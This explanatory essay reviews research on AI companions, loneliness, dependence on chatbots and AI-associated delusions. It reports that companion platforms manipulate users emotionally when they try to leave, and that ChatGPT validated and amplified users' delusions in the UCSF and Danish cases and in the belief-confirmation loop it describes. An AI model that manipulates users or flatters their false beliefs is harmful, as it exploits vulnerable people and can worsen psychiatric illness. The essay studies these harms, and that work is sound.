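*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how people use chatbots. The Character.AI survey, which first appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions*, covers 1,131 adults in the United States, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. The outcome was a wellbeing score based on six questions, only one of which was about loneliness.

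Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their favourite chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Users evidently can't be clearly divided into those who want company and those who want entertainment.

Companionship users had lower wellbeing than other users, whether researchers identified them by their stated main use, their descriptions of the relationship or their chat histories. The gap was wider among people more willing to disclose things about themselves. At an average willingness to disclose, people who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.28 lower on wellbeing than other users. The gap grew to 0.66 among people one standard deviation more willing to disclose (interaction coefficient −0.38).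 Among people one standard deviation less willing, companionship users scored about 0.10 higher, which is close to no difference.

This pattern is surprising because confiding in another person usually goes with better wellbeing. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for people, or people who are already unhappy may confide in chatbots more. The second explanation fits the donated chats, where conversations with high self-disclosure were often about emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%). Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was probably already unhappy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. The interaction was also significant only when the researchers relied on people's stated main use, which identified about 130 companionship users, and not when they used relationship descriptions.

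People with small offline networks more often wanted companionship and were more willing to disclose, so they more often had the combination that went with the lowest wellbeing. The interaction between companionship and network size was not significant, but the estimate of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28. That interval is wide compared with the link between companionship and wellbeing, which was −0.22 at an average network size.

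Zhang and colleagues did find that the association between overall intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing depended on network size. Among people with average-sized networks, wellbeing was 0.25 higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity. The interaction was −0.11, so the difference was about 0.36 for people with networks one standard deviation smaller and 0.14 for people with networks one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but it also means that the positive association between heavy use and wellbeing was stronger among people with smaller networks. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks, which is the opposite of what these estimates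 imply.

The intensity score is also flawed because it combines time spent using chatbots with emotional connection to them. People who enjoy their chatbots will score higher, and people who are enjoying themselves tend to report higher wellbeing.

### Surveys in which lonely people do better

A large study of Japanese adults found that people who used AI companions tended to have higher wellbeing, and that this link was strongest among the loneliest (cited in Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*).

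Chen and colleagues' survey of older adults in Guangzhou found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than others, especially if they had few human contacts. The survey also asked the 168 users about emotional dependence, such as whether they felt unsettled when the AI was unavailable. Each extra point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar human networks. A two-point difference in dependence therefore corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 points in loneliness, more than the average gap of 1.2 between users and non-users.

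People who used AI for companionship tended to be less lonely than non-users, but among users, those who depended on it more tended to be lonelier. Neither comparison shows whether AI use caused the difference. Sociable, curious older people may be more likely to try a chatbot, and lonelier users may be more likely to depend on one.

### Why the findings differ

The length of the studies explains much of the difference in their results. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two hours. A researcher who measures loneliness right after the conversation will find a 6-point drop. Averaged over a 16-hour waking day, the drop is only 0.75 points, which a researcher using a questionnaire two weeks later would probably miss.

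Comparisons with journaling fit this explanation. De Freitas reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did in the short term, while Li and Dunn's team found no difference after two weeks. Their journaling task was only one sentence long, which if anything should have favored the chatbot.

Fading relief would explain why long studies find no benefit, but not why they would find harm. If Folk and Dunn's result is real, something else must be making people lonelier, such as less contact with other people.

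The choice of comparison matters most when researchers compare chatbots with humans. In the 15-minute experiment, the human was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never hear from again. In the two-week trial, the human was also a stranger, but a fellow student on the same campus. Unsurprisingly, the student was harder for a chatbot to match.

However, loneliness didn't fall in either group, so Sam didn't look ineffective merely because journaling helped equally. A six-week study that De Freitas cites found lower loneliness among college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion than among students who received nothing. That product may have been better than Sam. Students who used it may also have reported less loneliness because they expected it to help, an expectation that students who received nothing didn't have.

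The most favourable surveys come from Japan and China and the least favourable from English-speaking countries, but the samples differ in too many other ways to attribute this to culture. Everyone in the Guangzhou survey was at least 60, and many used general-purpose assistants such as DeepSeek. Three quarters of the Character.AI respondents were 35 or younger, and that platform is built around invented characters. Evidence from English-speaking countries is also not all unfavourable, since the experiments that found short-term relief took place in the United States. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need to ask similar people in several countries the same questions about the same kind of use.

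How much human contact people already have seems a more promising explanation. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends they could talk to instead of a chatbot, while an older person who has lost a spouse and rarely goes out may have nobody. The Guangzhou survey and the link between intense use and wellbeing on Character.AI fit this explanation, but the companionship result on Character.AI does not support it. None of these studies randomly assigned severely isolated people to use a chatbot or go without. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who might also be the most vulnerable to further isolation.

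### Does AI add to human contact or replace it?

Whether talking to AI helps in the long run may depend on what it replaces. Ben loses little if he talks to an assistant instead of watching videos. But if he talks to it instead of calling his sister, he may feel better that evening and be lonelier by the end of the month. Ana's use increases her contact with other people, because the assistant helps her make a phone call she would otherwise have avoided.

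Liu and colleagues argue that loneliness affects whether AI supplements or replaces human relationships. For people with satisfying relationships, AI is likely to remain a supplement. Lonely people may come to use it as a substitute, because they have less of the feeling of acceptance it gives them elsewhere in their lives. This is plausible, but it leaves out people who have no relationships to replace, although AI use could still reduce their motivation to find new friends.

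Experiments show that AI can add to human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes one in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI and half used AI for something unrelated, and those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. In the six-week study of a wellness companion, students also came to feel more connected to their university. Both uses directed people towards others, which most companion chatbots are not specifically designed to do.

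There is also some evidence that AI use replaces human contact. When regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, their in-person contact increased, which suggests that the assistants had been taking up some of the time they would have spent with people or meeting some of their need for contact. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. But some of those teenagers may otherwise have told nobody, in which case the AI did not replace a human conversation.

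However, the three-week Replika trial found no significant average effect on people's social health. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found in their survey of 404 companion-chatbot users that how much people used chatbots did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use and the size of people's social networks did. The time someone spends with a chatbot is evidently a poor measure of how much human contact it replaces.

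The chatbot's design could matter as well. If Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it, a chatbot that seems to need its user might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, but also give the user less reason to call anyone. De Freitas warns against this kind of design. He describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, including making them feel guilty for neglecting the chatbot. He argues that such tactics draw on people's urge to care for others and may redirect it from other people to the AI.

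## Who becomes dependent on AI, and why?

Researchers have tried to explain who becomes dependent on AI by looking at people's characteristics, how much they use AI and what they use it for.

The best predictor of dependence so far is what people use AI for, though there is little evidence that these uses cause it. Users' traits were only weakly associated with dependence in a year-long study, but strongly associated with it in some one-time surveys. These results conflict partly because researchers use "dependence" to mean different things, from losing control of one's use to relying on an assistant for information.

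### Nine characteristics and four motives

Suh and colleagues recruited 114 adults from an experiment that Chandra and colleagues ran in summer 2024, and surveyed them again in August 2025. They first tested whether nine characteristics predicted problematic AI use at the follow-up: age, education, gender, race, household size, loneliness, impulsivity, mental-health status and earlier AI use. Together these explained 14% of the variation in problematic use. Only age was significant after correction for the number of tests, with older participants reporting more problematic use.

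Suh and colleagues call this result inconclusive because 114 people are too few to reveal small effects. A large effect of earlier loneliness is unlikely, however, because a difference of one standard deviation in loneliness changed predicted problematic use by 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.15. A substantial effect of having a mental health condition remains possible. People with a condition scored 0.21 points higher than others, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.47, and the top of that range is large relative to the scores' standard deviation of 0.68.

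Loneliness and problematic use had a correlation of 0.29 when people reported both in the same survey. The correlation was only 0.03 between problematic use and loneliness reported 14 months earlier, so there is little sign that lonely people went on to become dependent.

Motives predicted problematic use better. In August 2024, participants answered questions about why they used AI. The last column below shows how many points higher people scored on problematic use a year later for each standard-deviation increase in a motive, after adjusting for age, education and mental health.

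| Motive | What the person wants from AI | Difference a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Relief from loneliness, something to interact with | 0.33 |
| Escape | A way to avoid stress, responsibility or other problems | 0.31 |
| Entertainment | Enjoyment or diversion | 0.29 |
| Instrumental | Information, learning, better abilities | 0.20 |

The data don't support ranking the four motives from risky to safe. About half of the participants gave the lowest possible answers on the social and escape questions, and 38% gave the highest possible answers on the instrumental ones, which makes the figures hard to compare. When Suh and colleagues put all four motives into one model, they could not separate their effects. A general eagerness to use AI may matter as much as any particular reason for using it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, also links feelings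 of dependence to practical motives, such as making life easier and improving one's abilities.

The average motive score, together with age, education and mental health, explained 39% of the variation. Suh and colleagues conclude that companies should pay attention to what people seek from AI instead of profiling them in advance. However, people's motives were fairly stable. The correlation between overall motivation in 2024 and 2025 was about 0.75, so someone who was unusually keen one summer was usually still keen the next. Motives that last a year are not so different from traits, though they are more specific than loneliness or impulsivity.

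### From motive to problematic use

Suh and colleagues then asked what connects an earlier motive to later problematic use. One candidate was emotional use, which they measured in 2025 with two statements about using AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties." Another was frequency of use. For each candidate mediator they fitted two equations, leaving out here the terms for age, education and mental health:

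mediator = a(motive)

problematic use = b(mediator) + c′(motive)

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the association that runs through the mediator. The direct effect, c′, is what remains. For the social motive, in standard deviations:

| | Through emotional use | Through frequency |
|---|---|---|
| a, from motive to mediator | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| b, from mediator to problematic use | 0.62 | 0.32 |
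| Indirect effect, a × b | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect, c′ | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Indirect effect as a share of the total | 77% | 22% |

People who wanted company from AI in 2024 tended to use it for emotional purposes in 2025, and people who used it that way reported more problematic use. Once the model included emotional use, wanting company had no significant association of its own with problematic use. Frequency of use accounted for much less than emotional use did.

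The two percentages come from separate models, so their sum of about 100 is a coincidence. For the instrumental motive, emotional use accounts for 94%, practical use for 47% and frequency for 39%, which total more than 100% because the mediators overlap. Suh and colleagues warn that these ratios are unstable in such a small sample. A model with all the mediators together is more informative. In that model, the social motive's indirect effect was 0.32 through emotional use and 0.05 through frequency, and practical use was no longer a mediator.

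The result for instrumental use is the most surprising. Ana started using her assistant to plan her weeks, but if she comes to rely on it to calm her down before every phone call, her original practical motive offers little protection. Suh and colleagues describe this as a drift towards emotional use. But they asked people why they used AI only once, in 2025, so they could not observe whether anyone's purpose changed.

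### Is emotional use a cause or a sign?

Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so problematic use could have led to emotional use. Someone who can't stay away from an assistant will often have it open when upset.

The two measures also overlap, since the problematic-use item about relieving helplessness or anxiety is nearly the same as the statement about managing feelings. The indirect effects remained when Suh and colleagues dropped that item, so the overlap does not fully explain them.

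The study measured frequency of use crudely. Participants reported how often they used each of 13 AI products, and the analysis used only each person's highest answer. The top option was "multiple times per day", so someone who asks three quick questions a day gets the same score as someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours. Crude measurement tends to make a factor look less important than it is, so the true gap between emotional use and frequency may be smaller than 77% to 22%.

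The study also lost many of the people for whom traits might have mattered most. Of the 149 people who finished the original experiment, 35 did not complete the follow-up. Those who dropped out were more impulsive on average, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Few of the remaining participants scored high for problematic use, so the results provide little evidence about how severe problems develop.

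The original experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to use an assistant in social and emotional ways, such as talking through personal struggles, for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. Neither group became measurably more dependent over the five weeks. A year later, problematic use averaged 1.68 in the first group and 1.52 in the second, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations that was not statistically significant.

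The lack of a clearer gap suggests that emotional use does not readily cause problematic use. But with 69 and 45 people left in the groups, the margin of error is about 0.38 standard deviations either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. Five weeks of assigned conversations may also affect people differently from turning to a chatbot every night because nothing else helps. If so, the need that leads someone to a chatbot would matter more for problematic use than the conversations themselves.

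### Surveys in which traits matter

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), the published version of their survey of 404 companion-chatbot users, Auren Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes explained about half of the variation in their sample, compared with the 14% that Suh and colleagues explained with nine characteristics. At first this looks like a contradiction, but the two teams were explaining different things. The half is variation in loneliness, and problematic use was one of the predictors:

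- Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, had the strongest association with loneliness (0.36).
- People with larger social networks were less lonely (−0.32).
- Problematic use came third (0.17), just ahead of agreeableness (−0.15).

Neurotic people tend to be lonelier whether or not they use chatbots, so most of this model is about loneliness in general. It does not show that neurotic people become dependent on AI.

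Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) surveyed 395 chatbot users in China for *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* and found that social anxiety alone explained 38.8% of the variation in dependence, a correlation of 0.62. They propose that chatbots let socially anxious people talk without risking a bad impression. If so, people with supportive friends and relatives should need chatbots less, and anxiety should be less strongly linked to dependence among them.

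The link between social anxiety and dependence on AI was slightly weaker among people with more social support. Each extra point of social anxiety was associated with about 0.56 more points of dependence among people with low support, and about 0.42 among those with high support. Adding this interaction to the model explained only another 0.7% of the variation in dependence. Socially anxious people with high support were still considerably more dependent than less anxious people with the same support.

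Shen and colleagues used a questionnaire that covers reliance on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions, and they stress that a high score does not indicate addiction. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so those in a gloomy mood may have reported more anxiety, more dependence and less support. The correlation of 0.62 between social anxiety and dependence probably overstates how well social anxiety would predict dependence a year later.

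Most of the evidence on personal traits leaves cause and effect unclear. Researchers have linked dependence on AI to social anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and insecure attachment, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that these studies do not show whether the distress came before or after the AI use.

### Profiles of users

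Different people become dependent in different circumstances, which an average association can hide. Auren Liu and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to group people with similar answers. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average companion-chatbot user.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
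| Lonely moderate | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |

Three of the groups are lonely, but only one of them has a high level of problematic use. The group with the highest level is less lonely than average. Its members have long sessions and strong feelings about their chatbots, but they have adequate social lives and say that the chatbot has improved their dealings with other people. This fits the finding that emotional use predicts problematic use better than loneliness does. Because these people report being fulfilled, it is also unclear how problematic their use really is.

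These seven profiles are rough descriptions rather than distinct kinds of people. A standard measure of how well groups separate runs from −1 to 1, and these profiles scored −0.04, meaning a typical person was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. The groups were also bound to differ on loneliness and problematic use, because those variables helped define them.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, used a related method, latent profile analysis, which models a sample as a mixture of hidden groups. It estimates the typical answers in each group and the probability that each person belongs to it. Their sample was 467 people from the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes. Three quarters of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

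The five profiles range roughly from people who treat the AI as an object to a small group (6.5%) with a very close bond. On a scale from 1 to 7, practical motivation averaged 4.6 in the most detached group and 6.95 in the most bonded one. Practical users and users who want a companion are therefore often the same people, so it is less surprising that a practical motive could precede emotional use. The bonded group was also the least lonely, although profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks did not measure dependence, so their results can't show whether a close bond tends to become a problem.

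### Seeing the AI as human-like

People who see a chatbot as something like a friend might find it harder to give up than people who see it as software. Psychologists call the tendency to see human qualities in things anthropomorphism. Ting Liu and colleagues studied it among 666 people in China. They recruited most of the participants from online communities for users of AI companions, and the participants mostly used products such as Xingye and Replika.

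People who saw their AI as more human-like were more dependent on it. Satisfaction of basic psychological needs, such as feeling accepted and free to express oneself, accounted for about a third of this association. Loneliness had no significant association with dependence once the model included these factors. But the link between satisfied needs and dependence seemed to be stronger among lonelier people (0.41) than among less lonely people (0.23), as we would expect if lonely people use AI as a substitute for other people.

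That result is fragile, because the interaction was smaller and not significant among the 583 people who used one of five named companion platforms. It was by far the strongest among the 83 people who used some other product, and it ran in the opposite direction among users of Xingye and Character.AI, though not significantly. The link between anthropomorphism and dependence is more robust, but some of it comes from similar wording in the two scales. The dependence scale includes feeling that the AI "really understands me as a person", and two of the anthropomorphism items are also about the AI understanding the user.

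In the three-week Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano measured the wish to connect with statements about wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now", which is closer to a passing state than to a trait. Participants with a stronger wish to connect humanized Replika more. The trial's main outcomes did not include dependence, so it did not test whether humanizing Replika leads to dependence.

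Guingrich and Graziano also explain why loneliness may be a poor measure of this wish. People who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop looking for company. In earlier research, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Ben, whose breakup is recent, might want company far more than someone who has been alone for ten years and stopped expecting any.

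People can also become close to an AI without believing that it has feelings. In Sahandi and Banks's data, belief that the AI could feel averaged 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint, even in the most bonded group. This does not necessarily contradict Ting Liu and colleagues, whose scale mostly measured how human the AI looks and sounds and how well it responds to emotions. Responding well to emotions may be enough to create a bond.

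How someone relates to a chatbot seems to depend partly on the person. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How people saw their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week the two views began to converge. The generic chatbot had none of the companion's history with the user, so much of the similarity probably comes from the user.

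De Freitas says the product matters too. He cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. But people who want closeness are more likely to choose Replika, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the product's design.

### Short experiments and slow changes

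Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, tested whether friendly conversation makes people dependent. They asked 52 students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes an evening over five days, and to keep a journal for another five days, in random order. Dependence averaged 2.66 out of 5 after the chats and 2.61 after journaling, which is not a significant difference. The students thought AI was much more empathetic after chatting with it, so they had evidently warmed to it without feeling that they needed it. (Their self-esteem was slightly lower than after journaling, but this was one of many outcomes, and the result was barely significant.)

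An average can miss a problem that affects few people. If one student in twenty had moved up by a full point and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.05 points, the difference Ho and colleagues observed. Their result makes it unlikely that a few friendly chats leave most people dependent, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a susceptible minority.

Dependence may also take longer than five days or five weeks to develop. In the group Suh and colleagues followed, scores on a separate dependence scale (5 to 20) rose from 6.0 to 6.9 over 14 months, with increases for 41% of people. Most of the rise came after the five-week experiment ended. AI products changed a lot in that time, so the rise may have had little to do with the users.

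### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement would disappear if researchers separated the kinds of dependence they measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on AI to get things done. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that five of the eight studies of emotional dependence it examined used addiction frameworks instead of measuring attachment. Social anxiety could strongly predict relying on a chatbot for advice but only weakly predict losing sleep because of it, and both results would be published as findings about dependence.

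Even emotional attachment to AI is not necessarily harmful. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which it was associated with greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self.

Traits might also affect dependence indirectly. Perhaps lonely or anxious people are somewhat more likely to want company from AI, people who want company are more likely to use it emotionally, and some of those lose control. The effect would then shrink at every step. Suh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between loneliness and the social motive. Multiplying this by the figures for the next two steps, 0.60 and 0.62, gives about 0.06. Their sample of 114 was too small to distinguish a correlation below about 0.19 from chance, so they would probably have missed the effect of loneliness even if this chain were real. Shen and colleagues' much larger figure for social anxiety doesn't fit such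 a chain, unless social anxiety is a far better predictor than loneliness or the single survey inflated the figure.

To test this, researchers would have to measure social anxiety, motives, emotional use and loss of control several times over a year or more, in a sample with many heavy users. If emotional use increased before people lost control, it would be a plausible cause and a useful warning sign. If people lost control first, discouraging them from talking to AI about their feelings would probably do little to prevent dependence.

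## Can AI use worsen delusions, mania or suicidal crises?

People who become dependent on AI can usually still tell what is real. A much smaller number have become delusional over days or weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, and some have needed hospital treatment.

Clinical records and chat logs suggest that chatbots can probably reinforce delusions in people who are already ill or at risk. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. For mania and suicidal crises, researchers have little more than a few individual cases.

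### Delusions, mania and psychosis-proneness

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026). Mania is a period of extreme, sometimes reckless energy and elevated mood. People in this state often sleep very little, and some develop delusions, typically about their own importance. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking.

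*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) describes proneness to psychosis as a continuum, from fleeting odd perceptions, which are common, to severe and distressing delusions, which are rare. Schizophrenia and related illnesses usually begin with a period of milder symptoms in the late teens to mid-twenties, an age when people also use AI heavily.

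"AI psychosis" is a popular term, not a recognized diagnosis (*An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026). Some psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because it leaves open what caused the illness.

### Three possible connections

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes three possibilities to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*:

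- Chatbot use causes psychosis in someone who was not predisposed to it.
- Chatbot use makes a predisposed person ill sooner, or more severely ill.
- Heavy chatbot use is a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

The regression equation for use and state can express all three possibilities. Here Y is the severity of psychotic symptoms, and state is 1 for people with a predisposition. If chatbots cause new illness, b is above zero. If they worsen illness in predisposed people, b + d is above zero. If the only link is that ill people use chatbots more, b and d are both zero, and the association comes entirely from selection.

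More than one of these can be true of the same person. Someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the mania, and then get worse because of the conversation and the lost sleep.

A chatbot can also become the subject of a delusion without affecting how ill the person is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists this among AI's possible roles in psychosis. A person who believes ChatGPT is sending him coded messages might have believed the same about his television in 1970.

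### The UCSF case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues at UCSF, 2025) describes the best-documented case, that of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they function.

Ms. A began using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. She asked it about everyday matters and whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave it details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock more information.

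In the chat logs, ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging in real life. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

Several hours later, Ms. A entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

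She had several risk factors besides the chatbot: she had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had hardly slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues conclude that she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis brought on partly by lack of sleep.

Three months later, she relapsed. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and air travel had cut into her sleep. ChatGPT now used a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

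Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the relapse is evidence against a causal role for the chatbot, because the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. But after reviewing the logs from the first episode, they were convinced that the chatbot had helped her delusions form in a way that a television or radio could not have.

I think the case is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to Ms. A's illness than that a chatbot can cause new illness in a healthy person. Ms. A introduced the idea about her brother herself, and ChatGPT made it sound more plausible. Both episodes followed lost sleep, stimulant use and intense chatbot use, so nobody can tell what would have happened without the chatbot.

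### Cases with more and fewer risk factors

In some cases the chatbot is a secondary factor. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered AI one of several influences on his behaviour and treatment, not the main cause of his illness.

Other patients seem to have had no predisposition. One was a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks before uploading about 200 pages of his diary and asking for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market, and ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged these beliefs. He became manic and spent five days in hospital. Seven months later he was well and working full-time, although he had never taken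 the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

His psychiatrists believe that ChatGPT contributed to his illness. He was also under considerable stress, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. His lack of earlier episodes is weaker evidence for ChatGPT's role than it seems, because everyone who develops a manic or psychotic illness has a first episode, often in their twenties. However, he reportedly slept about eight hours a night, so sleep loss, an obvious alternative explanation for Ms. A's illness, does not easily explain his.

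### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for such cases across the whole psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region. They searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Of more than ten million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, and these notes concerned 126 patients.

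Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. Petrova reports the main kinds:

| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorders | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions and other problems | 16 |

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

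Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about AI, so the researchers could count only cases that came up in conversation and that someone wrote down. The search would also have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. And the right denominator would be the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody recorded. (It is only a coincidence that OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%.)

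Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Mentions of harm increased over the period, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He says the study does not prove a causal link, but he still considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

In a larger study published in October 2026, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, because they had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. AI-related psychosis was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases (Dolan, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, 2026).

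We would expect that pattern if chatbots help to trigger psychosis. It could also mean that people in a first episode are more easily persuaded, because they have not yet learned to recognize their delusions or started treatment. But first-episode patients tend to be young, and young people use AI more. Clinicians may also search harder for a trigger in a first episode than in a relapse.

### Reports from users and their families

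Much of what researchers know about the content of these delusions comes from the press. A paper by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry* drew on 20 media reports, according to DIGIT. An earlier version covered 17 cases, in which the researchers found three themes, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Some people believed they were on a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, some believed the AI was conscious or godlike, and some believed it loved them. In several cases, ordinary practical use had gradually turned into a fixation.

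A later study, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 185 reports submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

Among people who reported on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% had a psychotic disorder. Only 32% of all the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses, so the people in the other reports had not necessarily been healthy.

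Everyone in this sample believed a chatbot had done harm, so the sample cannot show how common harm is or what caused it. Clinicians also agreed only moderately about which reports described delusions. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the reports as an early warning and a reason to do better research.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

In July 2025, Buck and Maheux gave American adults aged 18 to 25 a 21-item questionnaire that screens for psychosis risk by asking about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored at or above the cutoff for elevated risk.

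| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| "I’ve discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI" | 17.8% | 3.6% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more often and more for emotional support. Their sessions were not significantly longer. Scores on all 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI correlated at 0.40 with scores on the screening questionnaire.

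Some of that correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice. Someone who feels persecuted will score high on a questionnaire about unusual experiences, and will probably also agree that others are using AI to harm her. Some of the statements about AI are also not clearly delusional. About 11% of low-risk people agreed that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, which is a political opinion that a healthy person might hold.

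The screening questionnaire is also broad. It placed 28% of the sample at elevated risk, and a clinician would need to examine those people to find out who was really at risk. Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether AI use had improved symptoms, worsened them or done neither. They did find that many people with such symptoms talk to chatbots about them, so chatbots could influence those symptoms.

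### The belief-confirmation loop

The leading explanation for how a chatbot could worsen a delusion is a feedback loop. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues named it after a rare condition in which two people who are close come to share a delusion.

In a hypothetical case, a woman notices that her colleagues stopped talking when she entered a room. She asks a chatbot whether they were discussing her, and it replies that her instincts are worth trusting. The next day she notices every closed door. That night she tells the chatbot that she now suspects her manager of organizing a campaign against her, and it helps her list the evidence.

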